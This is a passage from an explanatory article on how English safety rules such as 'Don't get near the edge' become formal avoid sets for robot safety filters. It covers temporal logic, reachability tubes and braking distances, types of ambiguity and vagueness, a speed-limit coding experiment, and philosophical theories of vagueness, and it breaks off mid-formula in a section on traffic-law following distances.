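# Ambiguity in turning English safety rules into formal avoid sets

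## How an English safety rule becomes an avoid set

An avoid set is the exact set of states that a safety rule forbids a machine to enter. Robots, cars and chemical plants run on software that compares measurements with numbers, so a person or a program must turn a rule in ordinary English into such a set before the software can apply it. Computer scientists in formal methods have built languages in which every requirement has exactly one meaning, and control theorists have worked out how to compute what a machine with limited brakes and motors must do to meet a requirement.

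A delivery robot carries parcels across a loading dock, one side of which ends in a drop to the truck bay. The foreman says, "Don't get near the edge." A new human colleague would understand this without further explanation. But the robot's software needs three things that the sentence doesn't supply: a number for "near", a line on a map for "the edge", and a decision about whether the rule concerns the middle of the robot or its front wheel.

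### States, traces and the avoid set

A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one instant. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives position, heading and velocity as typical entries. Two numbers describe much of what matters about the dock robot: d, its distance from the edge in metres, and v, its speed towards the edge in metres per second.

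A trace is the sequence of states in one complete run. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, treat a system's behaviour as the set of traces it can produce. A formal requirement accepts some traces and rejects the rest, so two engineers who apply the same formula to the same trace must reach the same verdict.

A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a single state, such as "d is below 1 metre". Engineers usually build one from a numerical function. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) defines the predicate as true when the function is above zero and false otherwise. The function's value is worth keeping because it also shows how far the state is from changing the answer.

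The avoid set uses the same trick. An engineer picks a function l and puts into the set every state x at which l is zero or negative:

F = {x : l(x) ≤ 0}

The common choice for l is a signed distance, which is positive outside the forbidden region, zero on its boundary and negative inside it. Derajić subtracts a required minimum distance r from this. On the dock this gives l(x) = d − r, so the avoid set contains every state with d ≤ r. Papers also call it the failure set or the unsafe set, and they differ on whether it includes the boundary. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024), on the safety of four-legged robots, counts l = 0 as failure, as the formula above does, while Derajić counts it as acceptable. On the dock, this difference matters only when d is exactly r.

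An avoid set can depend on more than position. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), models a small car on a race track. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The car fails if it leaves the track or if its speed goes outside the range from 0.1 to 1.5 m/s, so a car moving at 0.05 m/s in the middle of the track is in the avoid set.

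### Always, eventually and until

The foreman's rule forbids the same states at every moment. Other rules involve order or deadlines, and engineers write those in a temporal logic, a formal language for what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a series of discrete steps. Signal temporal logic (STL), which goes back to Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, adds numerical predicates on measured signals and puts time intervals on the operators. Three operators do most of the work:

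| Operator | English rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| always | "Never come within a metre of the edge." | always (d > 1) |
| eventually | "Be back at the charger within ten minutes." | eventually, within 600 s (c < 0.1) |
| until | "Stay behind the yellow line until the truck has parked." | (y > 0) until (truck parked) |

The variable c is the distance to the charger and y is the distance behind the line, both in metres. Papers abbreviate the operators as G (for "globally"), F (for "finally") and U. This F is unrelated to the F used for the avoid set.

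The standard formal operator for "until" requires both that the robot stay behind the line until the truck parks and that the truck eventually park. If no truck comes all day, a robot that waited behind the line the whole time has violated the formula, though few foremen would say it broke the rule. Once someone notices this mismatch, it is easy to fix by also accepting any trace in which the robot stays behind the line forever.

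The operators also nest. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković translate a requirement that an electrical signal's size must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger fires, it must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. This second part becomes an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always". The translation is straightforward largely because the engineers who wrote the English had already included all four numbers, whereas a rule like "Don't get near the edge" has none.

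An STL formula gives each trace a score, called robustness, as well as a verdict. For "always (d > r)", the score is the smallest value of d − r along the trace. A positive score means the robot kept its distance with that much to spare, and a negative score means it came too close by that much. In the control theory below, the controller aims to maximize this same score. So for a plain "always avoid" rule, the formula and the avoid set express the same requirement.

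### The steps, in order

The first step is to translate the sentence into a logical formula, here "always (distance from robot to edge > r)", leaving the value of r and the meaning of "edge" undefined for now. This step requires choosing an operator, what it applies to, and whether there are exceptions. The foreman presumably has an unspoken exception for loading in mind, since a robot that may never approach the edge can never load a truck. That exception will be lost if it isn't added to the formula at this step.

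The next step, grounding, links the rule's nouns to particular objects and measurements. "The edge" could be the drop itself or the yellow line painted in front of it. "The robot" is also ambiguous. Derajić gives one formula that treats a robot as a point and another that takes the smallest signed distance over its whole footprint. For a robot 0.8 m wide that drives alongside the drop with its centre 0.5 m away, the point formula gives a distance of 0.5 m and the footprint formula gives 0.1 m.

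Then someone has to choose the numbers. In the dock example, this means choosing the threshold r that replaces "near". One engineer might pick 0.2 m, which is enough to keep the wheels on the concrete, while another might pick 1 m because people stay about that far from a drop. Both choices are defensible, and the rule's wording is consistent with both.

Setting the threshold completes the avoid set and is the last step that depends on what the foreman meant. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which a domain expert first specifies the failure set and everything after that is computed automatically.

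The automatic part begins with the backward reachable tube, which contains all states from which even the best control cannot guarantee that the system will stay out of the avoid set. The choices at this step concern physics: how hard the robot can brake, how much wind, slippery floor or sensor error to allow for, and how far ahead to calculate.

The last step is to add a safety filter, a controller that sits between the robot's ordinary planner and its motors. It overrides the planner's commands when they would lead into the tube and otherwise lets them through. The designer still has to choose how the filter intervenes. Wang and colleagues describe a switching filter that does nothing until the robot reaches the boundary of the tube and then takes over completely. In principle it interferes as little as possible, but the motion can turn jerky if the planner keeps steering the robot towards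 the boundary. The main alternative, a filter built on a control barrier function, solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the safe command closest to the planned one, which gives smoother corrections.

### The braking calculation

On the dock the tube fits on one line. Suppose the robot drives straight at the edge with speed v and can brake at no more than a. Under full braking it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It therefore comes to rest at d − v²/(2a) from the edge, and it stays out of the avoid set only if that is more than r. The avoid set d ≤ r has grown into the tube

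d − v²/(2a) ≤ r

for a robot that moves towards the edge. For one that stands still or moves away, the tube is just d ≤ r. Derajić works the same example with a wall in place of the edge. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) arrives at the same correction from the opposite direction, by showing what goes wrong without it: a robot that is exactly at its position limit and still moving will cross the limit, because no brake of finite strength can cancel its inertia.

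With a = 1 m/s², these are the distances at which the filter has to take over:

| Speed towards the edge | Braking distance | Take-over distance, r = 0.2 m | Take-over distance, r = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.2 m | 3.0 m |

If r is 1 m, the filter lets a robot heading for the edge at 2 m/s continue until it is 3 m away. The filter then brakes at full strength, and the robot stops two seconds later, 1 m from the edge. In practice, engineers make the filter act a little early to allow for delays in the electronics.

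Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so at 2 m/s braking accounts for most of the take-over distance with either threshold. But the two right-hand columns differ by 0.8 m in every row because the calculation simply adds the braking distance to r. A threshold that is 0.8 m off therefore produces a tube that is 0.8 m off at every speed. People may not notice this on a wide dock, but on a strip 2.5 m deep, the larger threshold rules out driving towards the edge at 2 m/s anywhere, while the smaller one leaves a little room for it.

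The physical assumptions and the look-ahead matter just as much. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it will go over the edge if the filter waits until 3 m to brake. A calculation that looks only one second ahead counts 1.5 m of travel at this speed, because the robot has not finished braking by then. It therefore classifies as safe some states from which the robot will enter the avoid set a moment later. An engineer can settle these questions by driving the robot on a wet dock and measuring, but a test drive can't show what the foreman meant by "near".

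Real robots turn as well as brake, and few of them live on a straight line. The general method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It assigns to each state a value V(x), the largest "smallest margin" that any control could still achieve from there:

V(x) = max over controls of (min over future times of l)

For a robot approaching the edge of the dock, this gives V = d − v²/(2a) − r. The tube is the set where V ≤ 0, and the filter's emergency action is the control that increases V fastest, which here is full braking. For the race car, Wang and colleagues computed V numerically on a grid over all five state variables. As on the dock, braking distance grows with speed, so the safe part of the track shrinks inwards from the boundary as the car goes faster, though the car can also steer away from the boundary.

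These grid calculations are slow, and each variable added to the state makes them much slower. Derajić describes them as too computationally demanding to repeat each time a moving robot sees new surroundings, and trains neural networks to approximate the result. The work needed to fix a misunderstanding therefore depends on which part of the rule was misunderstood. If only the threshold was wrong, the fix takes almost no computation, because replacing r by r + 0.8 lowers l, and hence V, by 0.8 everywhere, and the new tube can be found from the old calculation. If the grounding was wrong and "the edge" was a different edge, the shape of l changes and the computation has to start over, or at least update wherever the change matters. For learned filters, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that changing the failure set typically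 means redesigning or retraining the filter.

### Rules that forbid histories

Suppose the foreman adds a second rule about the strip where the forklifts turn: "Don't stay in the zone for more than 5 seconds." In STL this becomes "always (eventually, within 5 s, the robot is outside the zone)". An avoid set made of positions and speeds can't capture this rule, because the rule depends on how long the robot has been in the zone. A robot standing in the middle of the zone is within the rule after one second and has broken it after six. Its position and speed are the same both times, so no such set can contain one case and leave out the other.

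The cure is to put the relevant piece of history into the state. Alur and Dill equipped their automata with clocks that can go back to zero on certain events and otherwise record the time since the last reset. The dock robot needs one such clock, z, which runs while the robot is in the zone and returns to zero when it leaves. The state is now (x, z), and the rule has an ordinary avoid set again: all states with the robot in the zone and z at 5 or more. It even fits the earlier format. If s(x) is the signed distance to the zone, then

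l(x, z) = the larger of s(x) and 5 − z

is zero or negative exactly when both conditions hold.

The tube is then computed as before. Suppose the robot is standing still 2 m inside the zone and can accelerate at 1 m/s². It needs two seconds to get out, so the tube already contains that state at z = 3. The filter therefore has to start moving the robot three seconds after it entered, two seconds before it would break the rule.

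Adding the clock also means deciding whether it resets when the robot leaves the zone, which the sentence doesn't specify. If it resets on every exit, the robot can be in the zone all afternoon as long as it leaves for an instant every few seconds. Without the reset, the clock adds up all visits, and the robot is allowed only five seconds in the zone over the entire shift. "Stay" suggests the first reading, but the foreman, who is thinking about forklifts, might want neither.

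The same construction works for deadlines. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) handles "reach the target in time" by adding a timing variable and declaring unsafe every state in which the time is up and the system is still outside the target. The added variable makes the state space larger, and for some methods infinite, since a clock can run forever. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) keeps the number of states finite by stopping each timer one step past its deadline, since the exact time no longer matters once the robot is late.

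An "eventually" with no deadline is harder. "Recharge at some point" is a rule that no finite trace can break, since the robot may always recharge later. So, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, give a tiny example, a system with two states, 0 and 1, that can move to either in one step and has to reach 1 eventually. Waiting in state 0 never lowers the best achievable score, because 1 is always a step away. A controller that looks only at this score can therefore wait forever and never do the job. Their filter for temporal-logic rules guarantees that the system meets the rule if the formula contains no "until", or if every "until" has a time limit. ("Eventually" counts as a special case of "until" here.)

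So and colleagues also define failure directly over histories. Their failure set contains every history from which no future control can satisfy the formula. In the terms of the dock example, this is closer to the tube than to the avoid set, since it includes histories in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. They tested the filter on a small drone that had to reach a worksite and deal with a key, doors, wood and a saw along the way. Only the drone whose filter used the full formula met the specification. The drone with no filter and the one whose filter used only the collision rule crashed or got stuck.

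### What the guarantee covers

Much of a safety filter's appeal is that it comes with a proof. Derajić lists three premises for the control-barrier version: the barrier function satisfies its mathematical condition within the limits of the motors, the optimisation problem stays solvable throughout the run, and the certified region contains no failure states. None concerns where the failure set came from, so the guarantee holds for the set the filter was given, even if that set isn't what the speaker meant.

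In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) mark this gap by using one symbol for the failure set "in the human's mind" and another for the set their robot infers from the person's words and its camera images. They want a controller that respects the first set, but the filter they can compute uses the second. Fushimi and colleagues make the same point about formulas, noting that a system that commits too early to one translation may satisfy the formula but still conflict with what the user intended.

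Suppose the dock foreman had a metre in mind and the engineer typed 0.2. When the robot parks 0.3 m from the drop, the filter computes V as 0.1, which is positive, so it neither intervenes nor records a fault. The proof is sound, but the robot is far closer to the edge than the foreman would accept. If the foreman had meant 0.2 m and the engineer had typed 1, the robot would keep a metre away from an edge it was supposed to work beside, parcels would pile up, and somebody would come to look within the hour. People tend to notice an avoid set that is too large because it disrupts work, but one that is too small can go unnoticed for months, until someone happens to see how close the robot gets or its brakes turn out weaker than the engineer assumed.

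## Ambiguity, vagueness, context dependence and missing information

The engineer who typed 0.2 when the foreman meant a metre guessed one number wrong. English rules leave other things open too, and the fix depends on what is missing. If a word has two meanings, the speaker only has to say which one they meant, but if it has no sharp boundary, the speaker may never have had a number in mind to give.

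### Four gaps and their tests

A rule is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. The test is whether a listener can assert one reading and deny the other without contradiction. "Keep away from the bank" passes this test because a courier who parks outside a savings bank on a hill has kept away from the river bank but not from the financial one. Both readings give the formula "always (distance to the bank > r)", but "bank" refers to a different place on the map in each.

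In other sentences the formula itself changes. "Stop before the crossing" can mean that the robot must stop just in front of the crossing, or only that it must stop at some time before it gets there:

- (not on the crossing) until (speed is 0 and the crossing is less than 1 m ahead)
- (not on the crossing) until (speed is 0)

A robot that halts 200 m up the road and then rolls straight over the crossing satisfies the second formula and violates the first.

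A word is vague if it has borderline cases, in which a competent speaker who knows all the facts still can't say whether the word applies. Under the rule "drive slowly" in a car park, 5 km/h is slow and 50 km/h isn't, but people will hesitate or disagree about 18 km/h. A more accurate speedometer would help if they didn't know the speed, but it can't settle whether 18 km/h is slow. The rule clearly has the form "always (speed < r)", but the threshold r is left open. Philosophers disagree about whether vague words have hidden exact boundaries, but the engineer has to choose a value for r either way.

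Context dependence means that the same words set different boundaries in different settings. One test is to move the rule to another setting and see whether a clear case changes sides. Fifty km/h is clearly not slow in a car park but clearly slow on a motorway, so no single number can replace "slowly". The engineer needs a threshold r(c) that varies with the setting c, which might include the type of road and the weather. "Slowly" is also vague, because borderline cases remain even when the setting is fixed. A rule can depend on context without being vague. "Stay on my side of the line" has a sharp boundary, but the permitted side switches when the speaker walks across.

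Context dependence can look like ambiguity, because someone could say that 50 km/h both is and isn't slow, with two different roads in mind. But "slowly" has the same meaning in both cases, and only the speeds that count as slow change with the road. An ambiguous word like "bank" has a few separate meanings, which a dictionary lists.

Underspecification is the absence of information that the formal version must contain. One can test for it by writing out the formula and checking which word each number or condition replaces. Those that replace no word are missing from the original sentence. In "always (speed < r)", r replaces "slowly". But a useful formula for "Stop before the crossing" also needs a minimum duration for the stop, since a robot that stands still for a tenth of a second has stopped, and no word in the sentence corresponds to that duration. The sentence also leaves out whether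 the robot must stop when nobody is waiting to cross.

The formal language determines which slots exist. "Recharge eventually" is complete in LTL. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that asks users about unclear requirements before translating them, defines STL so that every temporal operator has an interval with a start and an end. In that version of STL, "recharge eventually" is incomplete because it has no deadline.

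| Gap | Test | Part of the formal rule it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Can a listener assert one reading and deny the other? | The structure of the formula, or a predicate in it | "bank" |
| Vagueness | Do borderline cases remain when all the facts are known? | The threshold | "slowly" at 18 km/h in a car park |
| Context dependence | Do the same words set another boundary elsewhere? | A parameter that varies with the setting | "slowly" in a car park and on a motorway |
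| Underspecification | Does the formula need something that no word supplies? | An empty slot | how long to "stop" |

### All four on the dock

"Don't get near the edge" has all of these gaps. "The edge" is ambiguous because it can mean the drop or the yellow line, and a robot with its wheels on the line may be near one but not the other. "Near" is vague because nobody can say whether 0.6 m counts. It also depends on context, since the foreman would probably want more room when people are working in the truck bay below, where a parcel could fall on them. A wet floor changes the tube but doesn't have to change what "near" means. The sentence also doesn't say which part of the robot counts or that loading is an exception.

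These choices give 16 possible avoid sets, because there are two candidate edges, two ways of measuring the robot and two thresholds, and the exception can be present or absent. Suppose the yellow line is 0.5 m from the drop and a robot 0.8 m wide drives alongside it. If the engineer measures from the robot's centre to the drop and sets r to 0.2 m, the centre may come almost within 0.2 m of the drop. If the engineer instead measures from the robot's whole footprint to the line and sets r to 1 m, the centre has to stay 0.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.9 m from the drop.

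The first combination is absurd, because half the robot's width is 0.4 m and up to 0.2 m of it could hang over the drop. Yet an engineer could defend either choice alone, since measuring from the centre is common and 0.2 m is enough when measured from the robot's side. The other extreme isn't much more useful, because on a strip 2.5 m deep with a wall behind it, the robot's centre would have to stay in a lane 0.2 m wide.

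### How other authors use the same words

Philosophers reserve "vague" for words with borderline cases. Requirements engineers, who write and check specifications for software and machines, use it more broadly. Fang and colleagues follow the engineers' usage and call requirements vague if they have "underspecified or imprecisely bounded constraints", a definition that covers both vagueness and underspecification as defined above. They use "ambiguity" only for requirements with two or more plausible interpretations. They divide vagueness into three types, based on whether the information missing from an STL formula concerns the time interval, a number or the logical condition.

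In one example from Fang and colleagues, if signal x1 exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x2 must decrease for the next 30 seconds. They class "decrease" as vague because the requirement gives no amount. A philosopher would say the amount is missing, not that the word is vague, since any fall, however small, is a decrease. "Soon", which Fang and colleagues also list, is vague by both definitions. They call "the next 30 seconds" ambiguous because the period could start when x1 first exceeds 0.2 or could lie anywhere in the window from 10 to 150 seconds.

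Supplying the missing amount creates a small ambiguity in their example. The user enters 0.5, and the requirement now has x2 "decrease 0.5", which could mean a fall by 0.5 or a fall to 0.5. The printed formula requires x2 to be below 0.5, which matches the second reading, so a signal that drops from 3 to 2.5 fails it.

Under the wider definition, a figure for how well a program detects "vagueness" covers both missing information and vague wording. A user can often supply a missing number when asked, but may have nothing more exact to offer than "soon".

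"Ambiguity" has a wider use too. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, work with a temporal logic for what an agent or a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences with matching formulas by hand, and part of the collection targets five types of linguistic ambiguity:

| Type | What happens in the sentence | Example |
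|---|---|---|
| Right dislocation | A phrase comes after the clause it belongs to | "They can eventually ensure the game ends, the players" |
| Left dislocation | A phrase comes before the clause it belongs to | "The vending machine, Mary can ensure it will work" |
| Verb phrase ellipsis | The second clause leaves out a verb phrase that the first one contains | "Amanda has a strategy to … sell all the toys and Leo does too" |
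| Right node raising | Two joined clauses share an ending | "Bob has, but Albert has not, a strategy to ensure …" |
| Quantifier scope ambiguity | Words such as "every" and "a" can combine in more than one order | "Every agent can prevent a breach" |

By the assert-and-deny test, only the last example is clearly ambiguous. It could mean that each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one for each, or that there is one breach all of them can prevent, and the first can be true when the second is false. The sentences about the players and the vending machine put those words in unusual positions, but their meaning is clear. Such constructions are hard for a translation program to parse, which is a good reason to include them in a benchmark. Aruta and colleagues provide two reference formulas only for scope sentences where both readings are possible. Their list leaves out words like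 "bank" because they concentrate on ambiguities of syntax, which they consider easier to detect and verify.

Ellipsis can create ambiguities that their formulas don't capture. Another of their sentences says that a drone can guarantee "it will return to base" and adds that "the rover can too". Most people will take this to mean that the rover can guarantee its own return. But it could also mean that the rover can guarantee the drone's return, perhaps by towing it, and a listener can assert either reading while denying the other. The reference formula uses a single predicate, "at_base", for both vehicles, so it doesn't specify which of them has to be there.

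### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit seems more precise than "drive slowly" because it gives a number and a car's computer measures speed directly. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", an experiment in which programmers turned a speed limit into code.

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the experiment used 52 programmers who worked independently. Each received the same speed data from an hour-long commute and wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students, that the speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and that the researchers compiled realistic speed limits by hand. The students had two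 weeks to write their programs.

They worked in three groups with different instructions. One group had to enforce "the letter of the law", and another had to follow the law's intent. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains the difference as ticketing every violation versus tolerating minor ones. The third group received a written specification, which a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed for accuracy, and a spoken briefing on it.

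For this one drive, the programs wrote anywhere from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, especially those who had coded the letter of the law, found that their programs wrote far more tickets than a police officer would.

For example, a car on a road with a 50 mph limit might record these speeds, once a second for ten seconds: 49, 51, 52, 51, 49, 51, 62, 63, 56, 49.

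| The program issues a ticket for | Tickets |
|---|---|
| every reading above 50 | 7 |
| every unbroken stretch above 50 | 2 |
| every unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 |
| every stretch above 50 that lasts at least five seconds | 0 |

If the car recorded its speed ten times a second, the first program would issue about 70 tickets for the same driving, and the other programs' totals would hardly change.

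The speed limit supplies the predicate "speed is above 50" and little else. Programmers writing ticketing software must also decide what counts as one offence. Shay and her co-authors report that their programmers could treat each reading as an offence or merge consecutive ones, and could let duration affect severity or ignore it. Lawmakers had little need to settle these questions, because an officer with a radar gun sees only moments of a drive. By the tests above, the limit is underspecified. The instruction to follow the intent of the law adds vagueness, because "minor" has borderline cases.

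The tolerance is also left unstated, and officers have long supplied one by habit. Ars Technica puts the usual allowance at 5 to 10 mph. Some allowance is practical, since the Prius exceeded the limit on hilly roads even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote such laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They note that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Speed cameras in Washington, D.C. are set to ticket only drivers more than 11 mph over the limit. *Data Enforced* (2021) reports that on one road with a 50 mph limit, the cameras therefore act only above 61 mph. A year after enforcement began there, 99% of drivers were at or below that threshold and the average speed was 50 mph.

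Some of the differences between these programs would not matter for a robot. A safety filter doesn't need to count offences, so the first two programs in the table would produce the same avoid set. The third would produce one that starts at 55 mph, and the fourth would need a clock in the state, like the rule about the forklift zone. Someone would still have to choose among these options for a self-driving car. If the filter treats 50.1 mph as a failure, it will have to start braking before the car reaches 50 mph on every downhill stretch.

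The programmers were also students without legal training, and better preparation might have narrowed the differences. Shay and her co-authors therefore recommend a software specification and rigorous testing. Adding a lawyer may not be enough. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that tells users how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced programs that gave wrong advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants didn't recognize the errors. The statute was harder to encode than a speed limit, since they chose it for its mixture of definite and open-ended provisions.

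When the researchers asked the speed-limit programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

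## Vague words and the choice of a threshold

Fifty-two programmers disagreed about how to apply a speed limit, even though it specifies a number. Rules such as "don't get near the edge", "drive slowly" and "be careful on the stairs" don't specify one. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), a paper on spoken instructions in virtual reality, reviews research on how people describe space. People say that a cup is next to the keyboard without giving the distance in centimetres, because their mental picture of the desk doesn't include it either. What counts as near also depends on the shape and function of the object. For example, a cup near a keyboard is within a hand's width of it, while a hotel near an airport can be 3 km away.

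"Careful" is harder still, because no single measurement determines whether it applies. A careful robot might drive more slowly, keep farther from people or carry one parcel at a time. The engineer has to choose which of these quantities matter before setting thresholds.

### The sorites argument

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows why every candidate number looks wrong. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, gives the classic version: a million grains of sand make a heap, "heap" has no sharp boundary, and so a single grain makes a heap. On the loading dock the argument goes like this:

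1. A robot 10 cm from the drop is near the edge.
2. If a robot at some distance is near the edge, a robot 1 cm farther away is near it too.
3. Therefore, a robot 30 m from the drop is near the edge.

Nobody on the dock would deny the first premise. Denying the second means accepting an exact cutoff, so that a robot at, say, 83 cm is near the edge but one at 84 cm isn't, and it is hard to see why that cutoff would be better than one at 85 cm. The conclusion is plainly false, yet it follows from applying the second premise 2,990 times.

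A sorites argument needs a series of values ordered along a dimension that determines whether a vague word applies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains. The dimension is distance for "near" and speed for "slowly." "Careful" involves several quantities, and we can make a separate argument for each by holding the others fixed.

Sorites arguments also come in pairs, one by addition and one by subtraction. By subtraction, a robot 30 m away isn't near the edge, and a centimetre can't make the difference, so a robot 10 cm away isn't near it either. A compiler (a program that turns English rules into avoid sets) that applied the centimetre premise literally would forbid the whole dock if it started at the edge, and nothing if it started at the far wall. Writing "d ≤ r" means rejecting this premise, and theories of vagueness differ on what rejecting it involves.

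### A hidden boundary, a range or a matter of degree

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defended the epistemic theory in *Vagueness* (1994). On this theory, the second premise is false, because some exact distance separates near from not near, though nobody can find out what it is. The way people use the word "near" fixes that distance, but the connection is too complicated for anyone to trace.

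If Williamson is right, a correct r exists for the foreman's rule, and the engineer's value is almost certainly off by an unknown amount. Asking the foreman won't help, since the foreman can't know the boundary either. The engineer could treat r like an uncertain physical quantity and pick a value that is probably large enough, but could never check it by measurement, as one eventually can with a physical estimate. A survey would show where people stop saying "near", which may not be where the boundary lies. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, rejects such exact borders as indefensible.

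According to Kit Fine's 1975 theory, supervaluationism, speakers have left the boundary of "near" open. Many ways of sharpening the word respect all the clear cases, and no single one is right. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible thresholds on the dock run from 0.3 m to 1.5 m. Then a robot at 0.2 m is near the edge, a robot at 2 m isn't, and for a robot at 0.6 m it is neither true nor false that it is near. Every sharpening has a cut-off, so the second premise is false on all of them. It is therefore true that some distance is the last near one, although this isn't true of any particular distance, a result many people find hard to accept.

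A compiler built on this theory would store the range of r and compute two avoid sets, one of the states that every sharpening forbids (d ≤ 0.3) and one of the states that at least one sharpening forbids (d ≤ 1.5). How the robot should treat states that are only in the second set depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory does require some consistency between rules. If the foreman adds "Sound the horn when you're near the edge", a sharpening must use the same r in both rules, unless the context has changed. Otherwise the robot could stand in one spot and count as near the edge for the horn rule but not for the ban.

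The range has vague ends too. If 1.50 m is an admissible threshold then surely 1.51 m is, and the sorites argument starts again with "admissible" in place of "near". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Collins argues that Rosanna Keefe's supervaluationist theory fails to accommodate it. A philosopher can reply that "admissible" is just another vague word, but an engineer's program needs two exact ends, so the range has replaced one arbitrary number with two. The range may still be worth having if the engineer puts the ends where hardly anyone would dispute them, but the wider it is, the more often the robot will be at a distance the rule leaves undecided.

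Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. Membership in a fuzzy set comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Let "near" be fully true up to 0.3 m and fully false from 1.5 m, with an even slope in between:

μ(d) = (1.5 − d) / 1.2

A robot at 0.6 m is then near the edge to degree 0.75. Each centimetre on the slope lowers the degree by 1/120, so every step of the second premise is at least 0.99 true in one common fuzzy logic. Yet 120 such steps lead from complete truth to complete falsehood. This explains better than the other two theories why the premise is tempting, and Collins suggests that fuzzy logic may be the way out of the paradox. But a degree of exactly 0.75 at 0.6 m is no easier to defend than a boundary at 0.9 m.

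The avoid set also has no room for degrees, since a state is either in it or not. If the compiler forbids every state that is near to degree 0.5 or more, r comes out at 0.9 m. With a cut at 0.75, r is 0.6 m. The engineer who didn't know which distance to choose now has to choose a degree. (The robustness score of a temporal-logic formula may look like a degree of nearness, but d − r is a distance in metres from a threshold that someone has already picked.)

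Degrees are more useful where the robot's response can also vary. The engineer could let the permitted speed fall evenly from 2 m/s at 1.5 m from the drop to zero at 0.3 m, so that a robot 0.6 m away may move at up to 0.5 m/s. The avoid set is still exact, but moving a centimetre closer no longer takes the robot from having no restrictions to being banned from moving.

Any number the engineer chooses changes the meaning of the foreman's word. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantity words, notes that defining the range of such a word removes its borderline cases, so the word is no longer vague.

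### A passage that closes at 1.4 m

The exact number often doesn't matter much, since a robot that keeps 0.9 m from the edge behaves much like one that keeps 1 m. But it can matter if the only direct way to the truck is a narrow passage between a wall and the edge. If the passage is 2 m wide and the robot is 0.6 m wide, the robot can stay at most 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 m from the edge, with one side touching the wall. Any threshold above 1.4 m therefore closes the passage.

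| Threshold r, from the robot's side | Room to move sideways | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.2 m | drives through |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | drives through close to the wall |
| 1.3 m | 0.1 m | drives through if it steers accurately |
| 1.5 m | none | takes another route or stays where it is |

Raising r from 0.2 m to 1.2 m only moves the robot towards the wall, but raising it another 0.3 m stops deliveries through the passage. If the robot is already inside when the new threshold takes effect, every position it can occupy there is in the avoid set, and the filter's guarantee no longer applies because it covers only robots that start outside the tube. The value of r at which the passage closes also depends on the grounding. If the engineer measures from the robot's centre, the passage closes above 1.7 m.

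The range from 0.3 m to 1.5 m includes 1.4 m, so on Fine's theory it is neither true nor false that the rule lets the robot through. An engineer can use the map to calculate the values of r at which passages close before choosing r. The foreman may have no opinion on whether r should be 1.3 m or 1.5 m, but will have one on whether the robot should use the passage.

### How lawyers and engineers fixed a "sufficient" distance

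Traffic law has the same problem with the gap between two cars. The German road traffic regulation, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires a gap that is, as a rule, large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. For ordinary cars it gives no distance in metres. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, has a similar duty, and Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, turned it into logic. They too found no definition of how far a safe distance is, so they derived one by assuming that both drivers brake at the same instant and equally hard. The gap is safe if

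gap + (speed of the car ahead − own speed) × t > 0

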